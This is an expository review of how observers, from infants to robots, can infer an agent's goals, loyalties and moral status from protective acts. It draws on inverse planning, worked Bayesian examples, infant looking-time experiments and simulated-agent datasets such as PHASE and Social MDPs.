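# Inferring intentions, alliances and moral status from protective behaviour

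## What an observer can learn from another agent's protective behaviour

Protective behaviour is action that reduces a threat to another agent. A parent pulls a child back from the kerb, a musk ox stands between a wolf and a calf, and a bodyguard steps into the line of fire. Such acts involve a protector, the ward it shields, and a threat, and they give a bystander evidence about agents whose minds it cannot observe directly. Developmental psychologists, biologists, computer scientists and philosophers have each studied part of what can be inferred from that evidence. This matters in practice for machines that share space with people and animals, since they may have to judge from movement alone who means well and whose side someone is on.

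A simple example illustrates most of the difficulties. A robot sees an agent, G, move between another agent, C, and an approaching danger. The danger passes, C is unhurt, and G walks on. G and C might be people, animals or machines, and the robot has never met either of them.

When G protects C, an observer can ask what G was trying to do, whom G cares for or sides with, and whether C or G matters morally for its own sake. G's goal does not establish G's loyalties without a further premise, and G's loyalties do not establish anyone's moral status. People tend to answer all three questions at once because the answers go together in ordinary life: a mother who shields her son means to do it, loves him, and is right to think that he matters.

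### What each answer takes for granted

To infer a goal from G's movement, the robot has to assume that G chooses actions that roughly suit its goals and that G had noticed the danger. An agent walking to the gate and looking at its feet would have blocked the danger just as well. An injury to G wouldn't settle whether it meant to protect anyone, either. *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1996) gives the example of a gazelle that walks towards a hidden lion and is eaten. The lion benefits, but nothing in the gazelle exists for the purpose of feeding lions. The paper argues that biologists should look instead for design, meaning machinery whose structure makes sense as a way of delivering benefits to others. That argument concerns evolution, but an observer can look for something similar in a single act by checking how closely it fits the threat. If G speeds up when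 the danger speeds up, and shifts left when it shifts left, accident becomes a poor explanation.

Even if G did mean to shield C, an observer may not know why. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (Pepe, Woo and colleagues, 2026) lists moral values, social obligation, bias towards one's own group and the hope of a returned favour among the motives that observers may read into an act of help. It also separates two broader causes of helping. A disposition is a tendency to treat others well or badly, whoever they are. A relationship is a tie between two particular agents that affects how they treat each other but not how they treat everyone. G's act fits either cause, and an observer could tell them apart only by seeing whether G protects someone else. If G has a kind disposition, G should shield a stranger too, whereas a tie to C would not require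 this.

Pepe and her or his co-workers are not needed for the logic, but their experiments show it at work.

In two experiments, infants of 14 and 15 months watched one animated figure help a character push a boulder uphill and another figure push the boulder back down. Later, the same character needed someone to move a wall. The infants looked longer, the usual sign of surprise, when the former hinderer moved it (20.9 seconds on average, against 17.2 for the former helper). When a new character needed the wall moved, the difference disappeared (19.4 against 19.6). The infants seem to have inferred a relationship between particular individuals rather than a general tendency to be kind or unkind, though they had seen the helper help only one individual, which is weak evidence of general kindness.

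Both causes bear on the welfare weight λ, which is how much G values C's welfare relative to its own. Psychologists call it the welfare trade-off ratio, and it can be negative.

Inferring an alliance takes still more evidence. An ally is an agent that the observer can expect to support it or its side, so whether G is the robot's ally depends partly on C's relationship to the robot, which the scene does not specify. In *Toward a computational theory of social groups*, Pietraszewski (2022) asks how an engineer could build a robot that "sees" groups, and answers with four patterns of three-party conflict. In the pattern he calls defence, one agent attacks another and a third then attacks the attacker, which is some reason to think the defender and the victim are on the same side. He grants that the defender may only be punishing a wrong. On his account, agents form a group in conflict only where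 observers would expect them to be on the same side in the other patterns too. For instance, one might join the other's attacks, or an enemy might retaliate against one for the other's attack. A single rescue is only a small part of the evidence for such a group. His theory also covers only agents that impose costs on each other, so it does not apply if G protects C from a rolling barrel, where there is no opponent to side against.

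Qi, Vul and colleagues (2022), in *Triadic conflict "primitives" can be reduced to welfare trade-off ratios*, reply that the four patterns are evidence about the welfare weights between each pair. An attack shows a negative weight. They infer the other weights using structural balance theory, which holds that relations among three parties are stable when none or exactly two of those relations are hostile, so an enemy's enemy tends to be a friend. For the robot, this means that G's attachment to C counts in G's favour if C is friendly to the robot and against G if C is hostile. The theory describes a tendency, and the commentary acknowledges limits, noting that members of a group such as the United States Congress can loathe one another. It also assumes, for simplicity, that two agents weigh each other's welfare equally, which is not true of a bodyguard and an indifferent client.

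Inferring moral status from protective behaviour requires a different kind of premise. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* warns against inferring status from the strength of the reasons for protecting a being. A parent has a reason to protect her child that a stranger lacks, but the child's moral status is the same for both. Someone may have far stronger reason to save a human than a rabbit because the human would lose more by dying, even if the two have equal status. There can also be good reasons, for the sake of others, to treat a being as if it had a status that it lacks. Kant, for example, thought that cruelty to animals was wrong because it might lead people to mistreat humans.

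The robot could know G's motives completely and still not know whether C is a moral patient, because people also protect things that are not moral patients. Guards shield bank vaults, and soldiers have died for flags. G's own moral status depends on what G is, and a machine with no interests could make the same movement on instruction. An ally also need not be a moral patient, nor a moral patient an ally. A wounded enemy soldier is a moral patient but not an ally, while a guard drone may be an ally without having any interests to respect.

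### Running a plan backwards

Of the three questions, the one about goals has the most developed mathematics. Inverse planning takes an agent's actions and works out which goal would have made them sensible, the reverse of choosing actions to reach a goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare it to vision, which recovers a scene from an image that many different scenes could have produced.

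The method needs a model of choice. The usual one makes the probability of an action grow exponentially with its utility:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × utility of the action, given the goal)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to"; dividing by the total over all available actions turns the results into probabilities. The number β sets how consistently the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at high β it almost always takes the best action. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which applies the rule to situations described in words, notes that the rule is a common choice because it tolerates unsystematic errors. It does not account for systematic errors, which depart from good planning in the same direction every time. If fright always makes G freeze, for example, an observer who relies on the rule will mistake the freezing for a preference.

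Bayes' rule then runs the model in reverse:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability that the observer gave the goal before seeing anything.

To test whether people reason this way, Baker and his co-authors showed sixteen volunteers a film of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, pausing at various points to ask where the dot was heading. While the dot followed a path that was the shortest way to both goal A and goal B, people rated the two about equally likely. Once it had passed the wall and turned, they were no longer in doubt. In another version, the wall had a gap, and people rated B less likely much earlier if the dot went around the wall, since a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The options an agent passes up are therefore also evidence of its goal, so the robot can learn more from G's movement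 if it can see what else G could have done.

The best version of the model, in which the dot could change its goal along the way, correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal. But a crude rule, that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards, reached 0.96, and it did worse than the best model mainly on paths where the early movements gave the evidence about the goal. The models also assumed that the dot could see the whole maze, whereas G may not have seen the danger.

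Protection requires a utility that takes in someone else's welfare. The simplest form is

utility = own payoff + λ × the other's payoff

Qi, Vul and Powell (2025), in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, use the welfare tradeoff ratio, λ, to measure how much people value particular friends and acquaintances. At λ = 0 an agent is indifferent to the other, at λ = 1 it values the other's payoff as much as its own, and below zero it will give something up to harm the other. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) similarly gives a simulated robot a reward that includes another agent's reward times a weight, which is positive if the robot is helping, negative if it is hindering, and zero if it is neutral.

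A single choice gives only a bound on λ. If Alice is consistent and must choose between $5 for herself and $10 for Bob, she gives Bob the money when her λ towards him is above 0.5. She would make the same choice whether her λ was 0.6 or 2. Assuming that λ lies between −2 and 3, it would take 9 such choices with different stakes to get within 0.5 of the right value and 49 to get within 0.1. Because the threshold depends on the stakes, an observer can learn from how much an agent gives up to help.

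### The scene in numbers

The robot can now compare three explanations of what it saw. G may care for C. G may guard C only because C is useful, for example because it carries the water. Or G may have been passing by chance. The figures below are illustrative.

Suppose stepping in costs G 1 unit and saves C from losing 4.5, and β is 3. If G's λ towards C is 0.25, the act is worth 0.25 × 4.5 − 1 = 0.125 to G, and the choice formula gives a chance of about 0.6 that G steps in. Now suppose λ is zero, but losing its water carrier would cost G 1.125 units. The act is again worth 0.125, so the chance is the same. The two motives give the same result because the formula uses total utility, whatever its source. For the coincidence explanation, assume a 0.05 chance that G happened to cross at that moment.

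| Explanation | Prior | Chance of stepping in | Probability after the rescue | Chance of going on once C is useless | Probability after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G cares for C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 55% | 0.5 | 93% |
| C is useful to G | 0.2 | 0.6 | 37% | 0.05 | 6% |
| Coincidence | 0.5 | 0.05 | 8% | 0.05 | 1% |

Multiplying each prior by the chance of stepping in under that explanation gives 0.18 for care, 0.12 for use and 0.025 for coincidence. Dividing each by their sum, 0.325, gives the probabilities after the rescue. The probability of coincidence has dropped from one in two to one in thirteen. Care and use are both more probable than before, but the odds between them are still three to two. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another, is 12 for care against coincidence and 1 for care against use.

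After a second rescue of the same sort, the robot assigns a probability of about 60% to care and 40% to use, and further rescues of that sort do not change this. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited observations of the available kind could not settle which explanation is true.

Then C injures its back and can carry no more water, but G goes on protecting it. Stepping in is now worth −1 to a G that only wanted the water, so by the choice formula it would do so with a probability of about 0.05. For a G that cares, the probability is 0.5, a little lower than before because its concern may have depended partly on C's work. The likelihood ratio between care and use is therefore 10, and the probability of care rises to 93%. If G had stopped protecting C, the probabilities would have been about 40% for care, 50% for use and 10% for coincidence. Stopping would have been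 much weaker evidence against care than continuing is for it, because even a caring G holds back half the time in this example.

The 93% depends on the priors. A robot that started with 0.05 for care and 0.45 for use would end at about 50% for care and 45% for use after the same two observations. The 93% also depends on the list of explanations, because Bayes' rule divides probability only among the explanations the observer has considered. If G protected C for show, as an enemy can in a hidden-role game, it would shield even a useless C as long as others were watching, and the robot would count every rescue as evidence of care.

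An observation helps to separate rival explanations only if it is more likely under one than another. Rescues of a useful C, like steps along the stretch of maze that leads to both A and B, don't separate them. An observer who knows this can also decide when to keep looking. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a treasure hunt in which players could pay a little to watch a better-informed agent take one step, or pay more to move themselves. People mostly watched until further steps would give them no useful information. A model that combined inverse planning with the costs matched how long they watched, with a correlation of 0.83. Players watched for 2.86 steps on average on one map, and for 7.0 when the map had two more wizards who might have held the amulet they needed.

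The most useful situation for the robot to observe depends on which explanations of G's behaviour are still possible. How G responds to a stranger in danger helps the robot tell whether G is generally kind or protects C because of a tie between them. How G acts when it believes nobody is watching helps the robot tell whether G cares or is only trying to look as if it does.

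## Infants watching a figure step between an attacker and a victim

Developmental psychologists have tested the comparison between a companion and a stranger on infants who cannot yet talk. The infants watch a short film in which one shape attacks another and a third steps between them. The researchers then record which character each infant reaches for, or how long the infant looks at what the characters do next.

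*Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions* (Zeng, Gill and Sommerville, 2026) describes a 32-second version of the film in which all three shapes have eyes. A yellow circle chases a blue circle twice around a white octagonal cage, hitting the blue circle and squashing it against a wall, with a sound at each blow. A red square inside the cage moves along with the chase. The cage opens partly after 9 seconds and fully after 31. As the yellow circle speeds towards the blue one again, the square comes out and moves between them, and the film stops when the yellow circle runs into the square. In a companion film, the square stays on the side of the cage away from the fight and leaves through the bottom, and the yellow circle hits the blue one a final time.

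The cage makes the square's goal easier to infer because it explains why the square did not intervene at first. The square also kept following the chase, which shows that it had noticed the danger. A robot watching G in the open would rarely have either clue.

### Reaching for the one that stepped in

*Preverbal infants affirm third-party interventions that protect victims from aggressors* (Kanakogi et al., 2017) reports six experiments with 132 infants aged 6 and 10 months. In the first, 20 six-month-olds watched two films in which a light-blue ball attacked a yellow one while a cube looked on. The cube moved between the balls in one film, and a cube of a different colour did not intervene in the other. After showing each film four times, an experimenter offered the infant two real cubes in the same colours and noted which one the infant touched first. Seventeen of the 20 chose the cube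 that had intervened, according to Kanakogi's 2018 talk *赤ちゃんは生まれながらに正しく，やさしいのか？* ("Are babies born just and kind?"). Random reaching would produce a split at least that lopsided about once in 400 experiments. The infants had watched the two films for about the same time, so they were not choosing the cube they had seen more of.

The infants might still have liked the intervening cube because it stopped things from bumping into each other, or because of the direction it moved. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with balls that had no eyes or other signs of life, such as moving by themselves. The collisions and the cube's movements stayed the same, but the infants split evenly, with 10 choosing each cube. When the balls had eyes but their contact was neutral, 8 chose the cube that came between them and 12 chose the other, so the infants favoured an intervener only when it interrupted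 an attack.

A choice between two cubes cannot show whether an infant is drawn to one or put off by the other. The cube that failed to intervene had watched an attack and moved away, and an infant might avoid it for that reason. In an earlier study, Kanakogi and other colleagues found that ten-month-olds preferred the victim of an attack to the attacker, but the infants might only have feared the attacker. The researchers therefore paired each character with a neutral object, and found that the infants both favoured the victim and avoided the attacker. None of the six experiments on interveners included such a comparison.

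The fourth and fifth experiments, with 16 six-month-olds each, tested what infants expected rather than what they liked. Judging by how long they looked at later events, the infants expected the intervener to help the victim rather than the attacker, and to act against the attacker rather than the victim. Kanakogi stresses that they saw the same act as good for one party and bad for the other. This interpretation credits them with more understanding than a general liking for peacemakers would. But the later events involved the same characters as the film, so the infants could have expected this whether they thought the intervener was kind to victims in general or attached to this one.

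### Whether the protector meant it

In the sixth experiment, both interveners saved the victim, one on purpose and the other by accident. Ten-month-olds chose the deliberate helper significantly more often, but six-month-olds did not. Kanakogi, quoted in Kyoto University's *Japanese research into the roots of justice may contain hints for solving social ills* (2017), gives one reason why this preference might develop later. To recognise a heroic act, a viewer must first understand who is stronger, then that the act is good for the victim and bad for the attacker, and finally that the hero acted deliberately.

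The evidence for the age difference is weaker than the evidence that infants prefer the intervener. There were 20 infants at each age, so at least 15 would have to choose the deliberate helper to pass the usual threshold of significance. Even if 70% of all six-month-olds favoured that helper, a sample of 20 would reach the threshold only about 42% of the time. The younger infants may therefore have noticed the helper's intention, even though too few of them acted on it for the experiment to detect. If they did miss it, they were judging by results, and would give full credit to a passer-by who blocked the danger by accident.

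Infants seem to have trouble for a while with the intentions behind failed acts. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2015), in *The Development of Infants’ Sensitivity to Behavioral Intentions when Inferring Others’ Social Preferences*, showed 12-month-olds a circle trying to climb a hill. When another character had helped it to the top, the infants looked longer if the circle later approached the hinderer instead of the helper, as if they had expected it to approach the helper. When the helper had tried and failed, they looked about equally long whichever character the circle approached. Their task was harder than that of Kanakogi's ten-month-olds because they had to infer the circle's preferences instead of relying on their own.

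Geraci and Franchin (2021), in *Is Defensive Behavior a Subtype of Prosocial Behaviors?*, distinguish an intervener, which stops an attack by getting in the way, from a defender, which attacks the attacker. They suggest that the defender has a stronger wish to punish. In puppet experiments they review, 20-month-olds preferred a puppet that defended a victim to one that did not, rewarded the defender, and expected a bystander to approach it. Intervening, though, is better evidence than defending that the protector cares about the victim. An agent with a grudge against the attacker has a reason to hit it whoever the victim is, but gains less from taking a blow meant for someone else.

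### Looking time

Kanakogi's fourth and fifth experiments, and both of the 2026 studies described below, use a method called violation of expectation. The infant watches events that should create an expectation, then sees one outcome that fits it and one that does not. If the infant looks longer at the outcome that does not fit, researchers take this as a sign of surprise. In Zeng and colleagues' version, the film froze at the end of the action and a coder timed how long the infant looked, stopping when it looked away for two seconds in a row or after 30 seconds. The infants took part at home by video call, and the experimenters asked parents to close or cover their eyes so that their reactions would not guide the child.

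Psychologists disagree about how much to infer when infants look longer at an outcome. Infants look longer at surprising outcomes but also at visually new ones, and an outcome can be both. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge the dispute, citing Paulus's 2022 paper *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method? Not anymore*. They defend the method by citing a 2024 review by Kunin and colleagues, which pooled many experiments and found that visual novelty and unexpectedness affect looking independently. They add that infants' looking often matches their other behaviour.

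Careful design can rule out some rival explanations. If two groups of infants see the same film and nearly the same outcomes, and differ only in which character they are judging, a difference between the groups is hard to attribute to how the pictures look. Ambiguous results are harder to prevent when infants look equally long at two outcomes. They may have expected neither, found both interesting, or lost track of the characters.

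### Does a protector share fairly with strangers?

Zeng and colleagues tested 160 infants aged 12 to 24 months. Infants in the attacker, protector and victim conditions all saw the film of the chase and the rescue four times. Others saw the film with the bystander, or one in which the three shapes moved at random and never touched. Then one character from the film divided four strawberries between two green triangles that the infants had never seen, giving them either two each or three to one and one to the other.

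Sharing with strangers is a good test of whether infants infer a protector's character from a rescue. A generally good character should make the protector more likely to treat two strangers, the green triangles, fairly, whereas a tie to the victim would not predict how it treats them. Average looking times, in seconds, were as follows.

| Who shared the strawberries | Unequal split | Equal split | What the infants seemed to expect |
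|---|---|---|---|
| Protector | 16.2 | 10.7 | Fairness |
| Victim | 13.5 | 9.5 | Fairness |
| Shape that had moved at random | 14.0 | 10.6 | Nothing definite |
| Bystander | 8.6 | 9.9 | Nothing definite |
| Attacker | 9.3 | 13.4 | Unfairness |

Infants looked longest when a protector shared unequally, and they responded very differently to the protector and the attacker, although the two groups had seen the same film. Zeng and colleagues conclude that infants infer moral character and place characters along a scale from good to bad.

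The comparison with the random movers weakens the case that infants thought especially well of the protector. The researchers scored each infant by the share of its looking time that went to the unequal split. On this score the protector did not differ reliably from a shape that had only wandered about (a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, against 0.82 between protector and bystander and 0.86 between random mover and attacker). Earlier experiments had found that infants in their second year often expect equal sharing from an agent they know nothing about. The protector may have kept the good opinion that infants extend to most agents, while the attacker and perhaps the bystander lost it. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the random shapes drew weaker expectations than usual because they did not move like agents with goals. If so, an ordinary agent would have scored higher than the random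 shapes, and the protector would stand out even less.

A second experiment, with 48 infants judging the protector and 48 the attacker, confirmed only part of the pattern. Infants again looked longer when the protector shared unequally (11.8 seconds against 9.1). For the attacker, the difference was no longer reliable (12.0 seconds for the unequal split, 13.1 for the equal one), though the two groups still differed. The experiment had no random movers for comparison, so it could not show whether a rescue raises an infant's opinion of the rescuer.

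Infants with siblings and full-time daycare distinguished the protector from the attacker, while infants with neither did not. Age made no difference. This analysis was exploratory, and the comparison at each extreme involved only 17 infants. Zeng and colleagues suggest that children who meet more peers have more chances to learn that people behave consistently from one situation to the next. This is in some tension with the 2017 suggestion by Kanakogi's co-authors that recognising heroism may be innate. If Zeng and colleagues are right, a machine could also learn how well one act predicts the next by measuring how consistently the agents it already knows behave.

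### Does a helper care more for some than for others?

Pepe and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from four experiments, each with 52 infants aged 14 and 15 months. In the first two, the boulder and wall experiments described earlier, infants expected a past helper to keep helping the same character but had no such expectation about a new one. A difference in one experiment and none in the next can arise by chance, so the researchers also compared the two experiments directly and found that infants' expectations differed reliably between the old character and the new one.

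In the third experiment, one wall blocked the path of the character that the helper had already assisted, another blocked the path of a newcomer, and the helper could move only one of them. If infants had inferred a tie between the helper and its old companion, they might have looked longer when it chose the newcomer, but they looked for 18.0 seconds when it helped the newcomer and 18.3 when it helped the companion. Pepe and colleagues suggest that both choices interested the infants because each gave them new information about whom the helper valued more. The infants had never seen the helper with the newcomer, and for all they knew it cared even more about that one. This explanation is reasonable, but it came after the result, and equal looking times can be interpreted in many ways.

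The fourth experiment tested that explanation. Three characters, A, B and C, each tried to reach a ball on a shelf in their own alley, with a helper on a plateau above. Infants saw three situations, three times each: the helper helped A when A was alone, B when A and B both needed help, and C when B and C both did. Then A and C both needed help for the first time. Infants looked longer when the helper chose A (8.74 seconds) than when it chose C (7.39 seconds), so they seem to have expected it to favour C.

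The helper had assisted A and C equally often, so the infants could not have distinguished them by counting past kindnesses. Pepe and colleagues argue that the infants placed the helper's care for each character on a single scale. When needs are equal, choosing B over A implies that the helper gives B's welfare a larger weight, λ, than A's, and choosing C over B implies a larger λ for C than for B. The helper should therefore choose C over A.

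Infants could also expect the helper to choose C without ranking anyone. The helper had passed A over three times and had never passed C over, so remembering who had been passed over would be enough. Adding a fourth character, D, would separate the two accounts. If the helper also chose D over C in the earlier scenes, both A and C would have been passed over by the time they met, and only an infant with a ranking would expect the helper to choose C. Under either account, the infants were keeping track of how the helper treated particular individuals, because they could not work out which of two characters the helper would choose just from knowing that the helper was kind.

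### Why the two studies disagree

Pepe and colleagues showed a character struggling with a boulder, a wall or a ball, with no one in danger, whereas Zeng and colleagues showed repeated violence that a protector stopped by taking the blow. Pepe and colleagues allow that infants might infer a disposition from how much effort or risk an act involves or how much harm is at stake, and that cruelty might reveal character more readily than blocking someone's goal does. If so, an observer could learn more about a helper by watching a rescue from attack than a push up a hill, and both sets of results could be right.

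The two studies also tested expectations about different kinds of later behaviour. Pepe and colleagues tested who infants expected to help a newcomer, and nobody is expected to help everyone. Zeng and colleagues tested who infants expected to share fairly between two strangers, and infants seem to expect fairness by default. Helping can reflect a preference for one character over another, but such a preference is a fault when dividing strawberries. In earlier studies, infants stopped expecting fairness from hinderers, and Pepe and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve judging character. Infants may assume that whoever hands out food is a leader or a caregiver, and an agent with hostile relationships may seem unlikely to be either.

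The difference in design matters most for the question about G. The two best-supported findings are that infants expect a helper to keep helping the same individual and that they treat protectors and attackers differently. Neither shows that seeing a rescue leads infants to expect the rescuer to treat strangers better. Pepe and colleagues found no such effect for help, and Zeng and colleagues could not separate it from infants' favourable view of nearly everyone.

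A direct test would combine the two designs. Infants would see a protector shield a victim, then see the attacker turn on a newcomer while the protector looked on. If they were more surprised when the protector stood by than when an agent with no history of rescue did, they would be expecting the protector to defend strangers. A second group could first see the protector shield several unrelated victims, since adults and older children infer a trait when someone behaves the same way towards many people. Pepe and colleagues propose a version of this test with even-handed helping.

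### Liking a helper and predicting one

In 2007 Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported that infants of 6 and 10 months preferred a character that had helped another up a hill to one that had pushed it down. Many experiments followed, including Kanakogi's, and attempts to repeat the original had mixed results. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports a far larger replication by ManyBabies, a collaboration in which many laboratories run the same infant experiment. Researchers in 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 in the analysis. When the climber was a character with a goal, 49.34% of the infants chose the helper. When it was an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the character that had pushed it up over the one that had pushed it down. Neither figure differed reliably from an even split, and the two did not differ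 reliably from each other.

If about half of the 567 infants saw the version with a living climber, the sampling error on the 49% is about plus or minus six percentage points. A preference of 60% would therefore have been clear, as would one as strong as the 17 in 20 that Kanakogi found. The first report also included an exploratory finding that might have explained the lack of a preference. Infants who had watched the films until they grew bored, and so had perhaps taken them in more fully, chose the helper more often. Lucca, Yuen and Wang (2025), in *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”*, withdrew this finding after the effect disappeared once they coded the two conditions properly.

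The result is strong evidence against a reliable preference for helpers in the hill scene at that age. It should also lower confidence in Kanakogi's first experiment, which used the same kind of choice with only 20 infants of a similar age. But it does not refute that experiment, because the ManyBabies films contained no attack, and stopping an assault may matter more to infants than pushing someone up a slope. PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* quotes Michael Frank, who founded ManyBabies, warning against concluding too quickly that the 2007 finding was wrong.

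The replication is much weaker evidence about whether infants can predict what a helper will do, because an infant can know whom a helper will help without wanting to play with the helper. Pepe and colleagues also tested older infants, aged 14 and 15 months, and point out that infants of about that age can form systematic expectations about helpers without preferring them. The lack of a preference therefore does not show that infants lack understanding.

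Other observers can also understand a social interaction without preferring the helpful party. Kanakogi describes a study in which adults who watched such films readily described the social relations between the shapes but preferred one only when they felt that a preference was socially desirable. He also mentions an experiment in which bonobos seemed to favour the stronger party over the helpful one. Adults can reverse their usual preference when they judge real people. Pepe and colleagues cite studies in which participants thought well of someone who behaved badly towards the participants' rivals. A preference thus depends on the observer's own tastes and loyalties as well as on what the agent did, whereas an observer can check whether a prediction is right.

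### What one rescue should lead a machine to expect

The infant research is useful for a robot because it separates the predictions. Suppose the robot has seen G shield C once. As in the earlier example, an agent steps in with probability 0.6 if it has a motive to protect someone and 0.05 if it doesn't. The robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that G is kind to everyone, 0.3 that G has a tie to C, and 0.5 that neither is true. These figures are again illustrative.

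After the rescue, the probabilities are 37% for kindness, 55% for a tie and 8% for neither. The chance that G will step in for C next time has risen from 33% to 56%, and the chance that it will step in for a stranger has risen from 16% to 25%. With other starting probabilities, G would still be more likely to protect C than a stranger, as long as the robot gives some weight to a tie, because a tie to C gives G no reason to protect a stranger.

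If the robot then sees G shield an unrelated party, the probability that G acted out of kindness rises to 88%, and the probability that G will protect the next stranger rises to 53%. If G walks past the unrelated party instead, a tie to C becomes the most likely explanation, at 70%.

"G is good" implies that G would share fairly, keep promises and refrain from attacking others, as well as shield a stranger. The infant experiments give little reason to infer all of this from a single rescue. A bodyguard, for example, may be brave at work but dishonest elsewhere. The robot would do better to keep a separate estimate for each kind of behaviour, and to let evidence about one affect another only to the extent that the two have been correlated in agents it already knows.

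The robot can't infer "G is on my side" from the scene alone. At best, the robot is a stranger to G, so the 25% applies to it too, and that figure is the chance of protection in an emergency, not of support in general. At worst, the robot belongs with the attacker. Kanakogi's six-month-olds expected the intervener to act against the attacker as well as for the victim. A robot that arrived with the attacker, or looks like the attacker, should expect G to act against it too, and the more firmly it believes that G protects C, the more reason it has to stay away from C.

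## Programs that recognise helping, hindering and guarding from movement

A robot has to recognise G's movement as protection before it can judge whether G is kind or attached to C. Researchers have built programs for a simpler version of this task, in which shapes move around a flat simulated world and the program infers each shape's goal. Some of these programs use visual cues, such as one shape getting closer to another, and others use inverse planning.

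Ullman, Baker and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Help or Hinder* (2009). They made 24 short films set in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. A small agent wanted to reach either the flower or the tree. A large agent, which could push the small one around, either wanted to reach one of the objects or wanted to help or hinder the small agent. Half the films had a boulder that only the large agent could move. Twenty adults guessed the agents' goals at four points in each film.

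The inverse planning model gives a large agent with a social goal this reward:

reward = ρ × (expected reward of the small agent) − cost of the action

The number ρ plays the same role as λ. A helper might push the small agent onto the flower, clear the boulder from its path or step aside. All of these count as help because they raise the small agent's expected reward, and the formula has no separate terms for pushing or blocking. The model then uses the choice formula and Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the observed steps.

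The researchers fitted the rival model to people's answers using ten cues, mostly distances and changes in distance. Overall it matched people's judgements nearly as well as inverse planning did, with a correlation of 0.77 against 0.83. It was slightly better at telling whether the large agent wanted the flower or the tree. But it could seldom tell helping from hindering, since an agent that comes close to push another forwards looks much like one that comes close to push it back. In one film, the large agent wandered over both objects and then stepped aside to block the small agent's path. This step was strong evidence of hindering for both people and the inverse planning model, but the cue model still gave no clear answer eight frames later.

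People and the inverse planning model sometimes disagreed too. In one film, the small agent had almost reached the flower when the large agent nudged it one step closer and then went off to the tree. People saw this as help, but the model did not classify it that way, because the small agent would have got there anyway and the nudge took the large agent some effort. Ullman and colleagues also note that a helper in their model acts only if the other agent has some chance of success, whereas people often help with goals they think are hopeless. The model would therefore misclassify the actions of someone who runs into a burning house too late to save anyone.

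### Five hundred simulated scenes

*PHASE* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same idea to generate films as well as to interpret them. Its 500 films last 10 to 25 seconds, and each has two agents, up to two objects and four coloured landmarks. The agents obey simulated physics and differ in size and strength, so a weak agent may struggle with an object that a strong one can carry. Each agent sees only what is in a cone in front of it.

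For each film, a program picks the layout of the walls, the agents' strengths and the agents' goals. A goal can be physical, such as taking an object to a landmark or getting away from the other agent, or social, meaning to help or hinder. A weight α, which can be 1, 0 or −1, determines which kind it is:

reward = (1 − |α|) × success at own goal + α × success at the other's goal − cost of the action

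At α = 1 the agent works only for the other's goal, at −1 it works only against it, and at 0 it ignores it. A planner chooses each agent's moves from what the agent has seen so far, and a physics engine computes what happens. The agents carry, block and chase without being scripted to do so. Because the researchers set the goals, they know the right answer for every film, which they could not be sure of with videos of real people.

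Their recognition program, SIMPLE, carries out the same process by revising a set of guesses. It starts with 15 candidate explanations, each specifying both agents' goals, weights and strengths. It simulates the movement each candidate would produce, and the further the simulated paths are from those in the film, the less probable the candidate becomes. It then picks a stretch of the film that a candidate explains badly and uses the movement there to propose a replacement. After six rounds, it calculates the probability of each goal by adding up the probabilities of the candidates that include it.

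SIMPLE identified the right goal 87% of the time and the right relationship (friendly, hostile or neutral) 88% of the time, compared with 97% and 99% for people. One neural network scored 40.5% on goals and 77% on relationships, and another scored 48.5% and 61%. When the programs used five seconds of film to predict the next five, SIMPLE's average error was a little over half that of two networks designed to predict movement.

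These comparisons favour SIMPLE in two ways. It used the same planner and physics engine that had produced the films, so it started with a correct model of how the agents behaved. The networks had to learn everything from 320 training films, which is very few for a neural network. Netanyahu and colleagues did check that the simulated agents behaved plausibly. Viewers rated how likely a human would be to act as the agents did, and the average was 3.98 out of 5, against 4.06 for films in which people steered the agents. A robot watching G would still have no such engine for the real world.

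α is also a crude version of λ because it takes only three values. An agent in PHASE either devotes itself to another or gives the other no weight, so the dataset has no agent like G, which valued C's welfare at a quarter of its own in the earlier calculation.

### Why helping and hindering are too few

A single positive or negative weight can't describe an agent whose treatment of another depends on how the other treats it. *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues, 2021) takes five basic interactions from microsociology, the study of face-to-face behaviour: cooperation, conflict, competition, coercion and exchange. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of repeated choice. It lists the possible situations, the available actions, how likely each action is to lead to each new situation, and the rewards. In the paper's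 Social MDPs, each robot's reward also includes its estimate of another robot's reward.

A cooperating robot adds the other's estimated reward to its own, and a robot in conflict subtracts it. The original Social MDPs could represent only these two interactions. For other interactions, the robot must also estimate what the other intends towards it. A competing robot subtracts the other's estimated reward if the other intends to hinder it, but adds it if the other intends to cooperate. In an exchange, each robot gives a small weight to the other's goal, and the exchange happens only if both are willing. For example, each robot might be near the object that the other wants, one near an axe and the other near a log, so they fetch these objects and swap them.

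The researchers generated 72 films of two robots in a small grid and asked 12 people to label the interactions. The table shows how often each observer picked the intended label, in per cent.

| Interaction | People | Extended Social MDP | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 93.4 | 84.5 | 76.3 |
| Conflict | 95.2 | 85.1 | 78.4 |
| Competition | 62.3 | 47.1 | 26.1 |
| Coercion | 72.4 | 65.1 | 28.3 |
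| Exchange | 87.6 | 81.4 | 19.7 |
| All five | 82.3 | 72.6 | 45.7 |

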